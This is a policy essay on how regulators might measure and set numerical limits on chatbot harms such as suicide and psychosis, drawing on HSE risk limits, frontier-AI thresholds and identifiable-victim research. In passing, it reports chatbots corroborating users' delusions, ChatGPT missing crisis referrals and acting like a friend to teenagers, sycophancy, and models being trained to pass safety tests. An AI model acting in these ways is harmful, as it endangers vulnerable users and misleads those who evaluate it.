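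Medicine has long used voluntary reports from doctors and patients to spot unexpected side effects. A similar scheme for chatbots could record the product, the model version, how long the person had used it, any earlier illness and what happened. It would be good at revealing new hazards, such as a sudden cluster of mania among users after an update, but poor at measuring how common they were, because publicity increases the number of reports.

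Better clinical notes would improve the hospital studies at little cost. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, recommends that clinicians ask which models patients use, why and how often, and whether that use affects their work and relationships. If a hospital asked every patient, researchers could calculate a rate among users and compare users with patients who did not use chatbots. A registry could combine results from many hospitals, which would help because 28 cases are too few to compare models or age groups.

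Investigators need a different method to study deaths, such as comparing people who died by suicide with living people of the same age and sex who had similar illnesses. Suppose 60 of 200 people who died had long nightly conversations with a chatbot, against 30 of 200 in the comparison group. The odds of such use would be about 2.4 times as high among those who died. This would be a strong reason to investigate further, but it would not prove that the chatbot use contributed to the deaths, because people often sleep less and withdraw from others as a crisis develops, and may talk to a chatbot more as a result. Investigators would need access to the conversations, with the family's consent, to help establish whether the crisis or the long conversations came first.

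Only the companies can supply the denominators. Outside researchers would need at least the number of users and hours of use by age group, country and model version, and the actual share of replies that fall short in high-risk conversations. An auditor could check that share on a random sample of conversations with names removed.

A randomised test of a safeguard could also measure its effect on deaths, if the company checked both groups against official death records. Among ordinary users, a trial would need nearly 800,000 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 15 suicides per 100,000 a year. Among people who have shown signs of suicidal planning, the death rate may be closer to 500 per 100,000, about the lowest rate that Owens and colleagues found in the year after self-harm. Detecting the same 50% rise would then take about 16,000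 people in each group. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people showed such signs in a single week of 2025, so the obstacles would be consent, privacy and access to death records more than a shortage of users.

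## Whether a numerical limit can be set for chatbot harm

Even with complete data, a regulator would have to decide what rate of harm was too high. HSE's numerical limits are the obvious model, but HSE proposed them "only for very limited categories of risk", such as deaths, so they include no figure for psychotic episodes or emotional dependence. HSE also wrote them to explain its own decisions, and asked anyone copying its approach to allow for the different context.

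A number has an advantage over a word like "reasonable". AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, writes that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept".

### What the limit would count

A hypothetical chatbot has a billion users and causes 1,000 deaths a year. Five million of its users confide in it during a suicidal crisis, and 900 of the deaths are among these users. They have 50 million such conversations a year, and the chatbot replies badly in 1% of them. A regulator could set a limit on any of the four figures below, but the company could improve each figure without making anybody safer.

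| Limit on | Figure for this chatbot | How it could improve with nobody safer |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per user per year | 1 in a million | More people sign up for recipes |
| Deaths per vulnerable user per year | 180 in a million | The company counts more people as vulnerable |
| Failed replies per crisis conversation | 1 in 100 | The company trains the chatbot to pass the test |
| Total deaths per year | 1,000 | Users move to an equally risky competitor |

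The average risk of death, 1 in a million, is at HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. But people in crisis face a risk of about 1 in 5,600, well above HSE's suggested maximum of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Everyone else faces a risk of about 1 in 10 million. If another billion people started using the chatbot only for recipes, the average risk would halve, but the number of deaths would stay the same.

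A limit per vulnerable user would deal with this, but someone has to define the group. A regulator could keep narrowing it, from teenagers to teenagers who use the chatbot at night, and then to those who have also harmed themselves before, until the risk exceeded any limit. The regulator would therefore have to fix the groups in advance, as HSE does with its hypothetical persons. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues more generally that AI risks presented as objective result from choices about what to name, measure and address.

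Three of the four figures also depend on knowing how many deaths the chatbot caused, and ordinary suicide statistics could not reveal an extra 1,000 deaths among a billion users. A company can directly measure only the rate of failed replies.

### One in a million among a billion users

Among a billion users, even an annual risk of death of 1 in a million means 1,000 deaths a year, but much lower limits exist. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, the same as HSE's limit for the public, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The table applies these figures to products with different numbers of users.

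| Individual risk of death per year | Deaths per year, 10,000 users | Deaths per year, 1 million users | Deaths per year, 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |

A cap on total deaths would not work by itself either. If the cap were 10 deaths a year for each chatbot, one with a billion users would have to meet Starr's design target, while one with 10,000 users could expose each of them to an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000. HSE considers any higher risk unacceptable even for workers.

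Tightening the individual limit as a product grows would be a mistake, because the risk to one person does not depend on how many others face it. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar mistake at chemical plants, where some engineers reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. The number of people belongs in a separate assessment of societal risk, and Stanley and colleagues want operators to consider both this and individual risk.

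For chatbots, the total is most useful for deciding how much a company should spend on safeguards. At £2.5 million per fatality prevented, eliminating 1,000 deaths a year would be worth £2.5 billion, before any allowance for gross disproportion. An app with a million users and the same risk per user would have one death a year, and eliminating it would be worth £2.5 million. A very large company should therefore buy safeguards that a small one could reasonably refuse.

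Stanley and colleagues describe other errors that a chatbot regulator could easily repeat. Some engineers calculate the risk to a whole group and compare it with a limit meant for one person, which can lead them to demand more protection than necessary. Others overlook that a limit on individual risk covers all the hazards a person faces, so a single hazard should account for only part of it. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, someone who used three chatbots that each carried that risk would face about three times the limit.

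Stanley and colleagues are consultants writing from experience and don't count how often these mistakes occur. But if specialists misapply limits to chemical plants, where the hazards and the people exposed are fairly well known, errors seem more likely with chatbots.

### Accidents with many deaths

HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is once in 5,000 years, an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The hypothetical chatbot causes 100,000 times as many deaths but would still meet the limit, because the deaths happen separately.

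HSE's later guidance for chemical sites turned this single point into a line. If F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, the upper limit is

F = 0.01 ÷ N.

An accident that kills at least 10 people must be ten times as rare as one that kills at least one. The limit for fatal accidents of any size is one in 100 years. With nearly three deaths a day, the chatbot would far exceed that limit.

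Neither result is very useful, because the line is meant for a single industrial site and the people near it. Domestic gas killed nearly 40 people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which would also exceed the line, but HSE did not conclude that people should stop using gas.

The criterion makes more sense for a faulty update, which can reach every user at once. If an update doubled the hypothetical chatbot's risk for three weeks, it would cause about 58 extra deaths. These would happen in different places, but a regulator could treat them as a single accident because they had the same cause, and ask how often the company should expect such an update. Nobody could promise fewer than one such update in 5,000 years for a product that changes every few weeks. But the comparison is a good reason to release updates to a small share of users first, since the same fault would cause less than one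 extra death on average if it reached only 1% of users for three weeks.

### Limits proposed for advanced AI

AI companies have promised to set their own limits, mainly for catastrophes such as a biological weapon attack. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to defining the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable.

A month later, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, with risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended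 using them to help set capability thresholds, which would guide most decisions. A chatbot regulator could similarly decide how many deaths were too many, estimate what rate of failed replies would keep deaths below that number, and test for failed replies.

The most detailed proposals come from Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley. Their *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises setting thresholds with a margin of safety, because estimates of risk and of safeguards are uncertain. They would measure any increase in risk against a suitable "base case" and involve people from outside the industry in choosing the threshold. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. Their eight risk categories do not include suicide or delusion, although persuasion and manipulation come close. But they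 warn that concentrating on catastrophic misuse can draw attention away from harm that models already do.

Companies have made little progress on the Seoul promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". The policies also did not show that companies had consulted the public about how much risk to accept. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any company appearing worse than the rest.

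A numerical limit matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy. If a company has promised only to avoid "unacceptable" risk, a violation would be hard to prove.

Government agencies, rather than companies, commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, according to CFG, a European think tank. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee, a group of MPs, wants the government to decide which risks society should accept and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

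A bad limit could be worse than none, because a company that met it could call an unsafe product safe. Khlaaf and Myers West make this argument about military AI. They contend that because no democratic body has settled how much risk from AI is tolerable, developers have set their own looser tolerances, which they justify by citing an arms race with China. Developers then borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" but use them for weaker checks, so a system can appear to meet standards it hasn't met. Starr, by contrast, thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with measuring the risk.

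The argument applies to chatbots too. If a regulator allowed 5% of replies in a crisis to be bad because current products could meet that limit, companies would soon cite the figure in advertisements and in their defences to lawsuits. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find it harder to notice when the standard slips.

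Margins of safety, a stated base case and public involvement should all carry over from catastrophic to everyday harm. A limit is easier to set for everyday harm because chatbot users already report it, so a regulator could set a provisional limit, collect evidence and revise it. Developers have to estimate the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack largely from what a model can do, because waiting for one to happen would be reckless. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends using incident records to refine and enforce limits.

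### The "unacceptable" rating of ChatGPT for Teens

Some people think the right limit for children is zero. On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe version, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

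The demand is for no exposure at all, but the test behind it allowed some failures. The Institute treats five severe harms as "Red Lines" and expects a chatbot to score at least 95% on each, so a product that failed 4% of the tests for each harm would have met the threshold. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT fell short on three of the five.

Besides the missed crisis referrals and parental alerts, the Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. However, *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions that would facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

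Besides disputing the timing of the parental alerts, OpenAI told Fried that its age-prediction system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection. It also said its own, larger dataset showed an increase in the crisis resources displayed to users under 18 during the period of the tests. That increase doesn't refute the Institute's finding, because the chatbot could still miss a quarter of the cases that needed a helpline number while displaying more numbers overall, either because more teenagers were in distress or because it reacted to more false alarms.

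The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. Parents can set Study Hours, during which the chatbot is supposed to tutor a teenager instead of supplying answers. The Institute objected that teenagers could easily leave this mode. OpenAI replied that it had designed the feature to be flexible. A pass mark can settle a dispute like this only if the tester and the company first agree on what the safeguard is for.

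OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, so the harsh rating does not obviously favour a sponsor. But the Institute has also rated the AI features in Google Search an "Unacceptable Risk", and it describes those features as unavoidable. If that rating also meant keeping children away from the product, they would have to stop using Google Search.

### Bans for minors and what they cost

Several American bills would set the limit by age. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* describes where they stood in August 2026. ITIF is a Washington think tank that opposes such bans, and its funders include technology companies.

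| Bill | What it would do for minors | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, US Senate | Ban AI companions for under-18s and require age checks | Approved unanimously in committee in April 2026 |
| CHAT Act, US Senate | Require a parent to register a minor's companion account | A version introduced in July 2026 drops this in favour of self-reported ages and protective settings |
| KIDS Act, US House | Require crisis referrals, among other duties, with no general ban | Passed the House in June 2026 |
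| AB 1064, California | Ban companion chatbots for under-18s, by ITIF's description | Vetoed by the governor |

The American KIDS Act is separate from the European proposal of the same name. States have also passed or considered laws that restrict younger children's access or require a parent's consent.

One argument for a limit of zero is that a child cannot properly consent to the risk. An adult may accept a small risk of death in exchange for company or convenience. A 14-year-old may not understand the risk, and a parent may know nothing about the conversations. The company earns money from the chatbot and could keep children from using it. On this view, nobody has the right to sacrifice one child's life so that a chatbot can help other teenagers with their homework, however many it helps. Tom Siegel, who leads the Youth AI Safety Institute, made a more practical argument to Fried, saying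 that parents can't hand over the care of their children to a product that is "still quite buggy".

Taken literally, a limit of zero deaths would also rule out swimming pools, school buses and most medicines for children. Societies accept some risk to children from all of these and work hard to reduce it.

Bans also cause harm, though it is harder to see. ITIF argues that a ban would cut off teenagers who have no therapist, or who want to ask privately about their health or sexuality because they can't do so safely at home. Adults would have to prove their age, and some have no government identification or don't want to give up their anonymity. Many children would get around the ban. ITIF also expects First Amendment challenges, because a ban would restrict access to speech.

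OpenAI argues in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that safe access to AI could bring personal tutoring to young people who now go without it. The company has an obvious interest in keeping them as users, but it accepts that responsibility for safety should not fall primarily on parents. ITIF, by contrast, thinks solutions to many of these problems should start with parents.

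The number of lives a ban saves depends on how many people evade it and how dangerous their alternatives are. Suppose companion chatbots cause 20 deaths a year among teenagers and prevent 10, a net toll of 10. If a ban stops 70% of the use and nothing else changes, chatbots cause six deaths and prevent three, so the ban saves seven lives a year. But if the remaining 30% of use moves to unregulated apps that are twice as dangerous, those apps cause 12 deaths and still prevent three, so the ban saves only one life a year.

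Nobody knows the figures, which weakens both sides' arguments. ITIF calls the benefits of AI companions "crucial" but asks Congress to fund more research because their effects are poorly understood. It defends sycophancy partly by arguing that users prefer it, and cites a study in which they preferred it even when the advice was bad. That finding supports restricting sycophancy more than it supports leaving it alone.

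How much children would lose from a ban depends heavily on what it covers. In the Institute's survey, 40% of American 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT when asked about chatbots, and many of them presumably use it for schoolwork. Banning it would remove many uses unrelated to companionship, while a ban limited to apps that simulate a friend or partner would preserve them. Because there is so little evidence that such apps help children, there is a reasonable case for keeping younger teenagers off them until companies produce some. The case for removing general chatbots is much weaker while a company can still improve the safeguards.

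A limit of zero is more useful as a rule for individual replies. A regulator could treat any reply that encourages a child's suicide as a breach and require the company to report it, find the cause and correct it. The company could not guarantee that such replies would never recur, but it would have no quota for them.

### Limits on failed tests

The remaining option is to limit failed replies, which regulators can measure before anyone is hurt. Following Koessler and colleagues, they could try to derive the limit from the number of deaths they were prepared to tolerate:

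expected deaths = crisis conversations × share of failed replies × chance that a failed reply leads to a death.

The hypothetical chatbot has 50 million crisis conversations and fails in 1% of them. If 0.18% of those failures lead to a death, 900 people die. To bring that down to 90, the company would have to cut the failure rate to 0.1%. But if only 0.018% of failures lead to a death, the chatbot already causes only 90 deaths at the 1% failure rate. Nobody knows the chance that a failure leads to a death even to within a factor of ten, so passing a test cannot establish that the number of deaths is tolerable.

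Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, which ITIF recommends as a model, tries to avoid a numerical limit by calling for testing to ensure that a chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. That standard is sensible for a product that competes with therapists, but it is hard to test because the best available figure for the harm therapy does comes from a survey with no comparison group. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick for military AI because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. Their objection has some force here too, since a flaw in a chatbot can affect everyone who uses it, while one therapist's bad habit affects a few dozen patients.

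A test is better suited to comparing versions of a model. The simplest rule would be that a new model may not fail more often than the one it replaces. GPT-5.2 answered more of the riskier suicide questions directly than GPT-5 did, so it would have broken this rule unless OpenAI could show that the extra answers were appropriate. In before-and-after tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that some protections had become worse with ChatGPT for Teens. Companies could make the same comparison before every release.

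The size of the test affects the result. Suppose a chatbot would pass 96% of all possible test prompts and the pass mark is 95%. With 100 prompts, it would fall below the mark by chance about one time in five. With 2,000 prompts, that would happen about one time in a hundred. To be reasonably sure that a dangerous reply occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations with no dangerous replies.

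A high pass mark also makes sense only if people agree on what a good reply is, and the clinicians who graded OpenAI's models often disagreed. Regulators would have to publish their guidelines but keep the test prompts secret so that companies couldn't train for them. They would also need a separate limit on unnecessary refusals, since a chatbot that ended every difficult conversation might otherwise pass easily. The tests should cover long conversations as well as single prompts.

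Under those conditions, a limit on failed tests can work as a requirement for release. Somebody other than the company should set the limit, with a margin of safety, and tighten it as products improve. The penalty for failing could be milder than a ban. A company could delay a new model or go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025, and users would still have a chatbot.

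## Identifiable victims and statistical victims

A limit on deaths or failed replies protects people whom nobody can name in advance, but public pressure on chatbot companies has often followed the deaths of particular people. In a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the American economist Thomas Schelling described how differently people respond to these two kinds of victim. He wrote that many strangers would send small change to a six-year-old girl who needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Hardly anyone would donate, he thought, on hearing that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths".

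The girl is an identifiable victim and the future patients are statistical victims. To value protecting the patients, Schelling suggested asking what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, which is the approach behind HSE's value of preventing a fatality. He left the girl out because he did not think a named person's death could be treated as an ordinary consumer choice.

Psychologists have tested whether people care more about identifiable victims than statistical ones, and philosophers disagree about whether people should. If people do care more about identifiable victims, a regulator may be pressed to prevent a repeat of one well-known chatbot death while neglecting a larger number of deaths that nobody has traced to a chatbot.

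### Four differences between the girl and the patients

Schelling's two cases differ in at least four ways. Donors know who the girl is. They have a vivid story about her, including her age, her brown hair and the approach of Christmas. She is certain to die soon without the operation, whereas any one hospital patient will probably survive. She is also the only person in the group at risk, so donors save the whole group, while better hospitals would save a tiny share of their patients.

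A news report about a chatbot death usually has all four features, while a forecast that a safeguard will prevent ten deaths among a million users has none.

*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested possible causes of the effect using pairs of invented accidents that differed in one main respect. Of the 127 participants, 86 rated each accident separately and 41 compared the two side by side. Describing an injured driver as a young secretary on her way to see her parents did not make people significantly keener to save her. Certainty mattered to those who rated the accidents separately: 26 gave ten certain deaths a higher priority than a risk expected to cause ten deaths, and six did the opposite. Among those who compared the accidents side by side, the split was only 11 to eight.

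The share of the group that a scheme would save had the clearest effect. Among people who rated the schemes separately, 44 gave a higher priority to saving all 25 people who would die at one road junction than to saving 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads, and 13 did the opposite. People who saw the two schemes side by side favored the junction scheme by 21 to three, so the preference apparently holds on reflection. But people may simply have thought that a scheme that saved everyone was more likely to work, as Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge.

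In a second experiment, 121 airport visitors imagined that they ran a hospital and had refused to pay for something with a 0.1% chance of saving a child. They felt about 0.8 points more responsible for the death, on a seven-point scale, if the child had already been in the hospital than if they had turned down a screening programme. The separate tests again found no reliable effect of vividness, and a photograph of an earthquake victim did not increase support for rescuing him. The share of the group again seemed to matter, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that this share might explain the whole effect.

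In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested the effect of identification by itself, without even a name or an age that might attract sympathy. In their laboratory study of 76 students, everyone started with $10 and half then lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Students who drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give gave an average of $3.42, while those who drew it afterward gave $2.12. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for such a small change.

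The effect was smaller outside the laboratory. Small and Loewenstein paid 234 people $5 each for a survey and invited them by letter to donate some of the money towards a house for one of four needy families. People gave $2.93 on average if the letter said the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 if it said the charity had yet to choose, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither version of the letter revealed which family it was.

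The best-known experiment, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), asked 121 people to donate to Save the Children. Half first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. Among those who didn't, people who saw a photograph and description of one girl gave an average of $2.83, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Among those who read the lesson, the averages were $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap almost entirely by reducing donations to the girl. If people respond to chatbot deaths in a similar way, urging the public to look at the statistics might weaken concern for a named victim without increasing it for anyone else.

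### What remains of the effect

These early results have not held up well. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explains about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal for money showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need. One of the largest studies, with 12,802 people, found a correlation of 0.004.

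Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same collection, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average fell to 0.002. They also repeated the experiment with the photograph of the girl, but with hypothetical donations. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists this 2024 attempt as a failure. Identification explained essentially none of the variation, and at most about 0.3%. People may answer differently when the money is real, so this result does not rule out an effect on actual donations.

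*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) found a small preference for helping identified patients, which disappeared when helping them meant saving fewer lives. People rated a medical project for three identified patients 8 to 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than one for three unidentified patients. But when they had to choose between one identified patient and three unidentified ones, only 13% chose the identified patient.

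The share of the group that a project helped had a much larger effect on Erlandsson's participants. They rated a project that treated six out of six patients 28 to 35 points above one that treated six out of 100. Even this effect depends on how researchers ask the question. *Numbing or sensitization* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two older experiments with 4,799 people in five samples. People preferred to save a larger share of a group in two samples and a smaller share in the other three.

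A related claim, that larger groups of victims tend to attract less help, has better support. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, supports it, but this claim is about how many victims there are, not whether anyone knows who they are.

On this evidence, people may slightly prefer to save an identified victim when nothing else differs, but few would knowingly sacrifice three unknown people to save one they can identify. Famous rescues do not show otherwise. When a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent her family more than $700,000. Being identified does not alone explain these donations, because most injured children are known to their parents and doctors yet receive nothing from strangers.

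No published experiment appears to have tested the identifiable victim effect on harms from chatbots or other AI. The donation studies are indirect evidence, because giving away a few dollars is unlike deciding whether a company may sell a product, and weeks of news coverage may influence people more than a paragraph in a survey. To test the effect directly, a researcher could tell all participants how many deaths a chatbot update prevented and caused, and tell half of them about one of the people who died. Detecting an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's average would take about 3,100 participants.

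### Whether an identified life should count for more

Many people hold that identified and statistical lives count equally. Every statistical victim who dies is a particular person. Jenni and Loewenstein credit the economist Kip Viscusi with the related suggestion that if identified lives deserve a higher value, perhaps statistical lives do too. Giving extra weight to people we can already name would make a person's claim to protection depend on when we learn who they are.

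Jenni and Loewenstein also doubt that the share of a group that dies should matter, because anyone can define the group differently. Suppose one vaccine kills the only ten people who have a sensitivity that no test can detect, and another kills ten people at random. The first kills everyone in the sensitive group and the second kills a tiny fraction of the population, but it is hard to see why that makes the first worse.

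The opposing view can rest on how concentrated a risk is, rather than on names or photographs. Suppose a clinic has five doses of a medicine. One patient will certainly die without all five. Five other people each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying, which one dose each would remove. The clinic can expect to save one life either way, yet many people would treat the patient who is certain to die. The philosopher Norman Daniels discusses choices of this kind in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012). He takes seriously the idea that concentrating a risk on one person strengthens that person's claim, but thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much weight this deserves.

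Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) offers a theory that would explain the preference. On this theory, a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, given that person's prospects beforehand. A complaint's strength depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it was. The patient who will certainly die therefore has a complaint five times as strong as anyone else's, and the other five cannot add theirs together. Frick treats this theory as only one part of morality, so saving enough additional lives could still outweigh the strongest complaint.

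Caspar Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) argues that if an action is in everyone's expected interest, we should take it, even if somebody is bound to end up worse off. Hare reasons that it would be fine to act in one person's expected interest, and that an action affecting a group can be made up of many such actions.

### A chatbot update that saves some users and fails others

Suppose a company could update how its chatbot responds to a million users in crisis. It expects the update to prevent 50 deaths a year and cause 20, but doesn't know who any of these people are. Someone who counts all lives equally would release it. Frick's theory and Hare's argument also support release because, as far as anyone can tell, the update lowers each user's annual risk of death by 30 in a million.

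The two sides would reach different conclusions if the company learned more about who was at risk. The new version might send people in crisis to a telephone helpline, so that all 20 extra deaths would occur among 1,000 deaf users. Their risk would rise by 2 in 100, while everyone else's would fall by about 50 in a million. A deaf user's complaint against the update would be about 400 times as strong as another user's complaint against keeping the old version.

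In another case, the company's staff can spend the day either getting help to one user who will almost certainly die without it or finishing a repair that will prevent three deaths among a million users next month.

| Hypothetical choice | If all lives count equally | If the strongest complaint decides |
|---|---|---|
| An update that prevents 50 deaths and causes 20, among unknown users | Release it | Release it |
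| The same update, with all 20 deaths among 1,000 deaf users | Release it, if there is no way to change it | Hold it back |
| One user in danger today, or three unknown users next month | Finish the repair | Help the user |

The company could usually add a text helpline for deaf users, which both sides would prefer. The last case is harder. Few of Erlandsson's participants chose one identified patient over three others, but 80% chose to treat four patients now rather than six in a year. Public support for helping the user might therefore have more to do with urgency than identity. Urgency is sometimes a good reason to help the user, since the company may find another way to protect next month's users.

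The case of the deaf users also shows a weakness in judging complaints by what the company knows. They were in the same danger before the company discovered the problem, but nobody could have said then that their complaint was stronger than anyone else's. A company could keep every complaint weak by never finding out whom its updates harm. A regulator who gave weight to concentrated risk would therefore have to require companies to look for such groups before releasing an update.

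### What a transcript reveals and what leaves no trace

Once the update is in use, the 20 people it fails are no longer statistical. If one of their families finds the conversation, the transcript can link a named person's death to the chatbot's exact replies, which is evidence that few products leave. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that responsibility and blame become more prominent when people judge a risk after the event. The transcript identifies the product as well as the victim, and Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt angrier towards identified wrongdoers than unidentified ones, and punished the identified ones more.

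The 50 people whom the update saves leave no public trace. Most of them cannot know that they would otherwise have died, whereas a driver who walks away from a wrecked car can see that the airbag inflated. The people saved also have little reason to publish a private conversation about suicide. If a quarter of the bereaved families and one in 100 of the people saved went public, newspapers could report five deaths and probably no rescues. Readers would reasonably conclude that the update was a disaster, although it prevented two and a half times as many deaths as it caused.

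The public record also leaves out a lot of harm, because some families never see the conversations and people who have recovered from a delusion may be too embarrassed to talk about it. But companies can find grateful customers to feature in their advertising. So chatbots aren't necessarily safer than the news suggests.

The asymmetry may also lead companies to choose worse safeguards. Suppose a different update gives users in crisis a helpline number and then ends the conversation. It prevents 20 deaths and causes 15, a net gain of five lives instead of 30. But the transcripts of those 15 people would show a correct referral and no dangerous reply, so a company worried about lawsuits and headlines might well prefer this version. To compare the two updates fairly, a regulator would need to know what happened to users after the conversation ended, including those the chatbot turned away.

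### Lyme Bay

In March 1993 four teenagers on a school canoeing trip died in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. Parliament responded with the Activity Centres (Young Persons' Safety) Act 1995, which led to compulsory licences for businesses offering activities such as climbing and canoeing to under-18s. The risk of death at activity centres had been low, so a regulator who looked only at the average risk would have seen little reason to introduce licensing.

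One could call this an error, because the four deaths barely changed the long-run average and the money might have saved more young people if the government had spent it on road safety. HSE warns that graphic images of harm often put regulators under pressure to act quickly, and that "regulating slavishly" is not the answer. A rule may keep imposing costs long after the concern behind it has faded. In a 2010 review for the government, Lord Young recommended replacing the activity licences with a code of practice.

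But the deaths also exposed safety failings at one centre that the average risk had hidden. A court convicted the company that ran the trip of manslaughter and jailed its managing director, whom former instructors had warned about safety the year before the deaths. Suppose that one centre in 100 is 100 times as dangerous as each of the others. The average risk could still be very low, but about half of all deaths would happen at the dangerous centres. A single death would raise the chance that the centre concerned was one of them from 1% to about 50%. A licensing inspector can identify the dangerous centres, which parents cannot easily do.

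HSE may let public concern outweigh a low average risk, as it did with gas in rented homes, especially if a hazard falls unfairly on the young or other vulnerable people. It also worries that an accident can destroy trust in the whole system of protection, including the regulator. These are good reasons to take the Lyme Bay response seriously, though a regulator that acted only to restore trust might choose a visible measure over an effective one.

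A death involving a chatbot can be informative in a similar way. If a transcript shows that the chatbot stopped offering help after several hours of conversation, the same fault may affect everyone who uses that version, whereas a badly run activity centre endangers only its own visitors. The transcript does not show how often the fault occurs or how many people the chatbot helps.

After a publicized death, a regulator could ask what it would have done if a safety test had revealed the same fault. If it would have ordered a repair, it should order one now, and the publicity has only alerted it sooner. If it would have done nothing, the victim's name and photograph are poor reasons to act. The regulator should also estimate how the repair would affect the users who are getting help, because the news won't cover them if they lose it.

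## What makes the public tolerate or reject a risk

Press coverage explains only part of why people tolerate some products and reject others. Americans put up with about 40,000 road deaths a year, yet many have opposed nuclear power stations, which have killed very few people in the United States. Researchers have studied the reasons since the 1960s, first by examining people's behavior and later by asking them for their views.

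### Starr's thousandfold difference

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had already arrived at an acceptable level of risk through "trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". He therefore used accident statistics to infer that level, an approach called revealed preference. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for a range of activities, and the benefit of each in dollars per person. He separated voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, from involuntary ones, where somebody else sets the terms. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would allow eight times the risk.

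Starr's results depend heavily on a few data points. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new lines to his figures. On their lines, doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The two lines crossed, so no single ratio separated them. The involuntary line rested on only four points. One was motor vehicles, which many people would call voluntary, and another was natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method.

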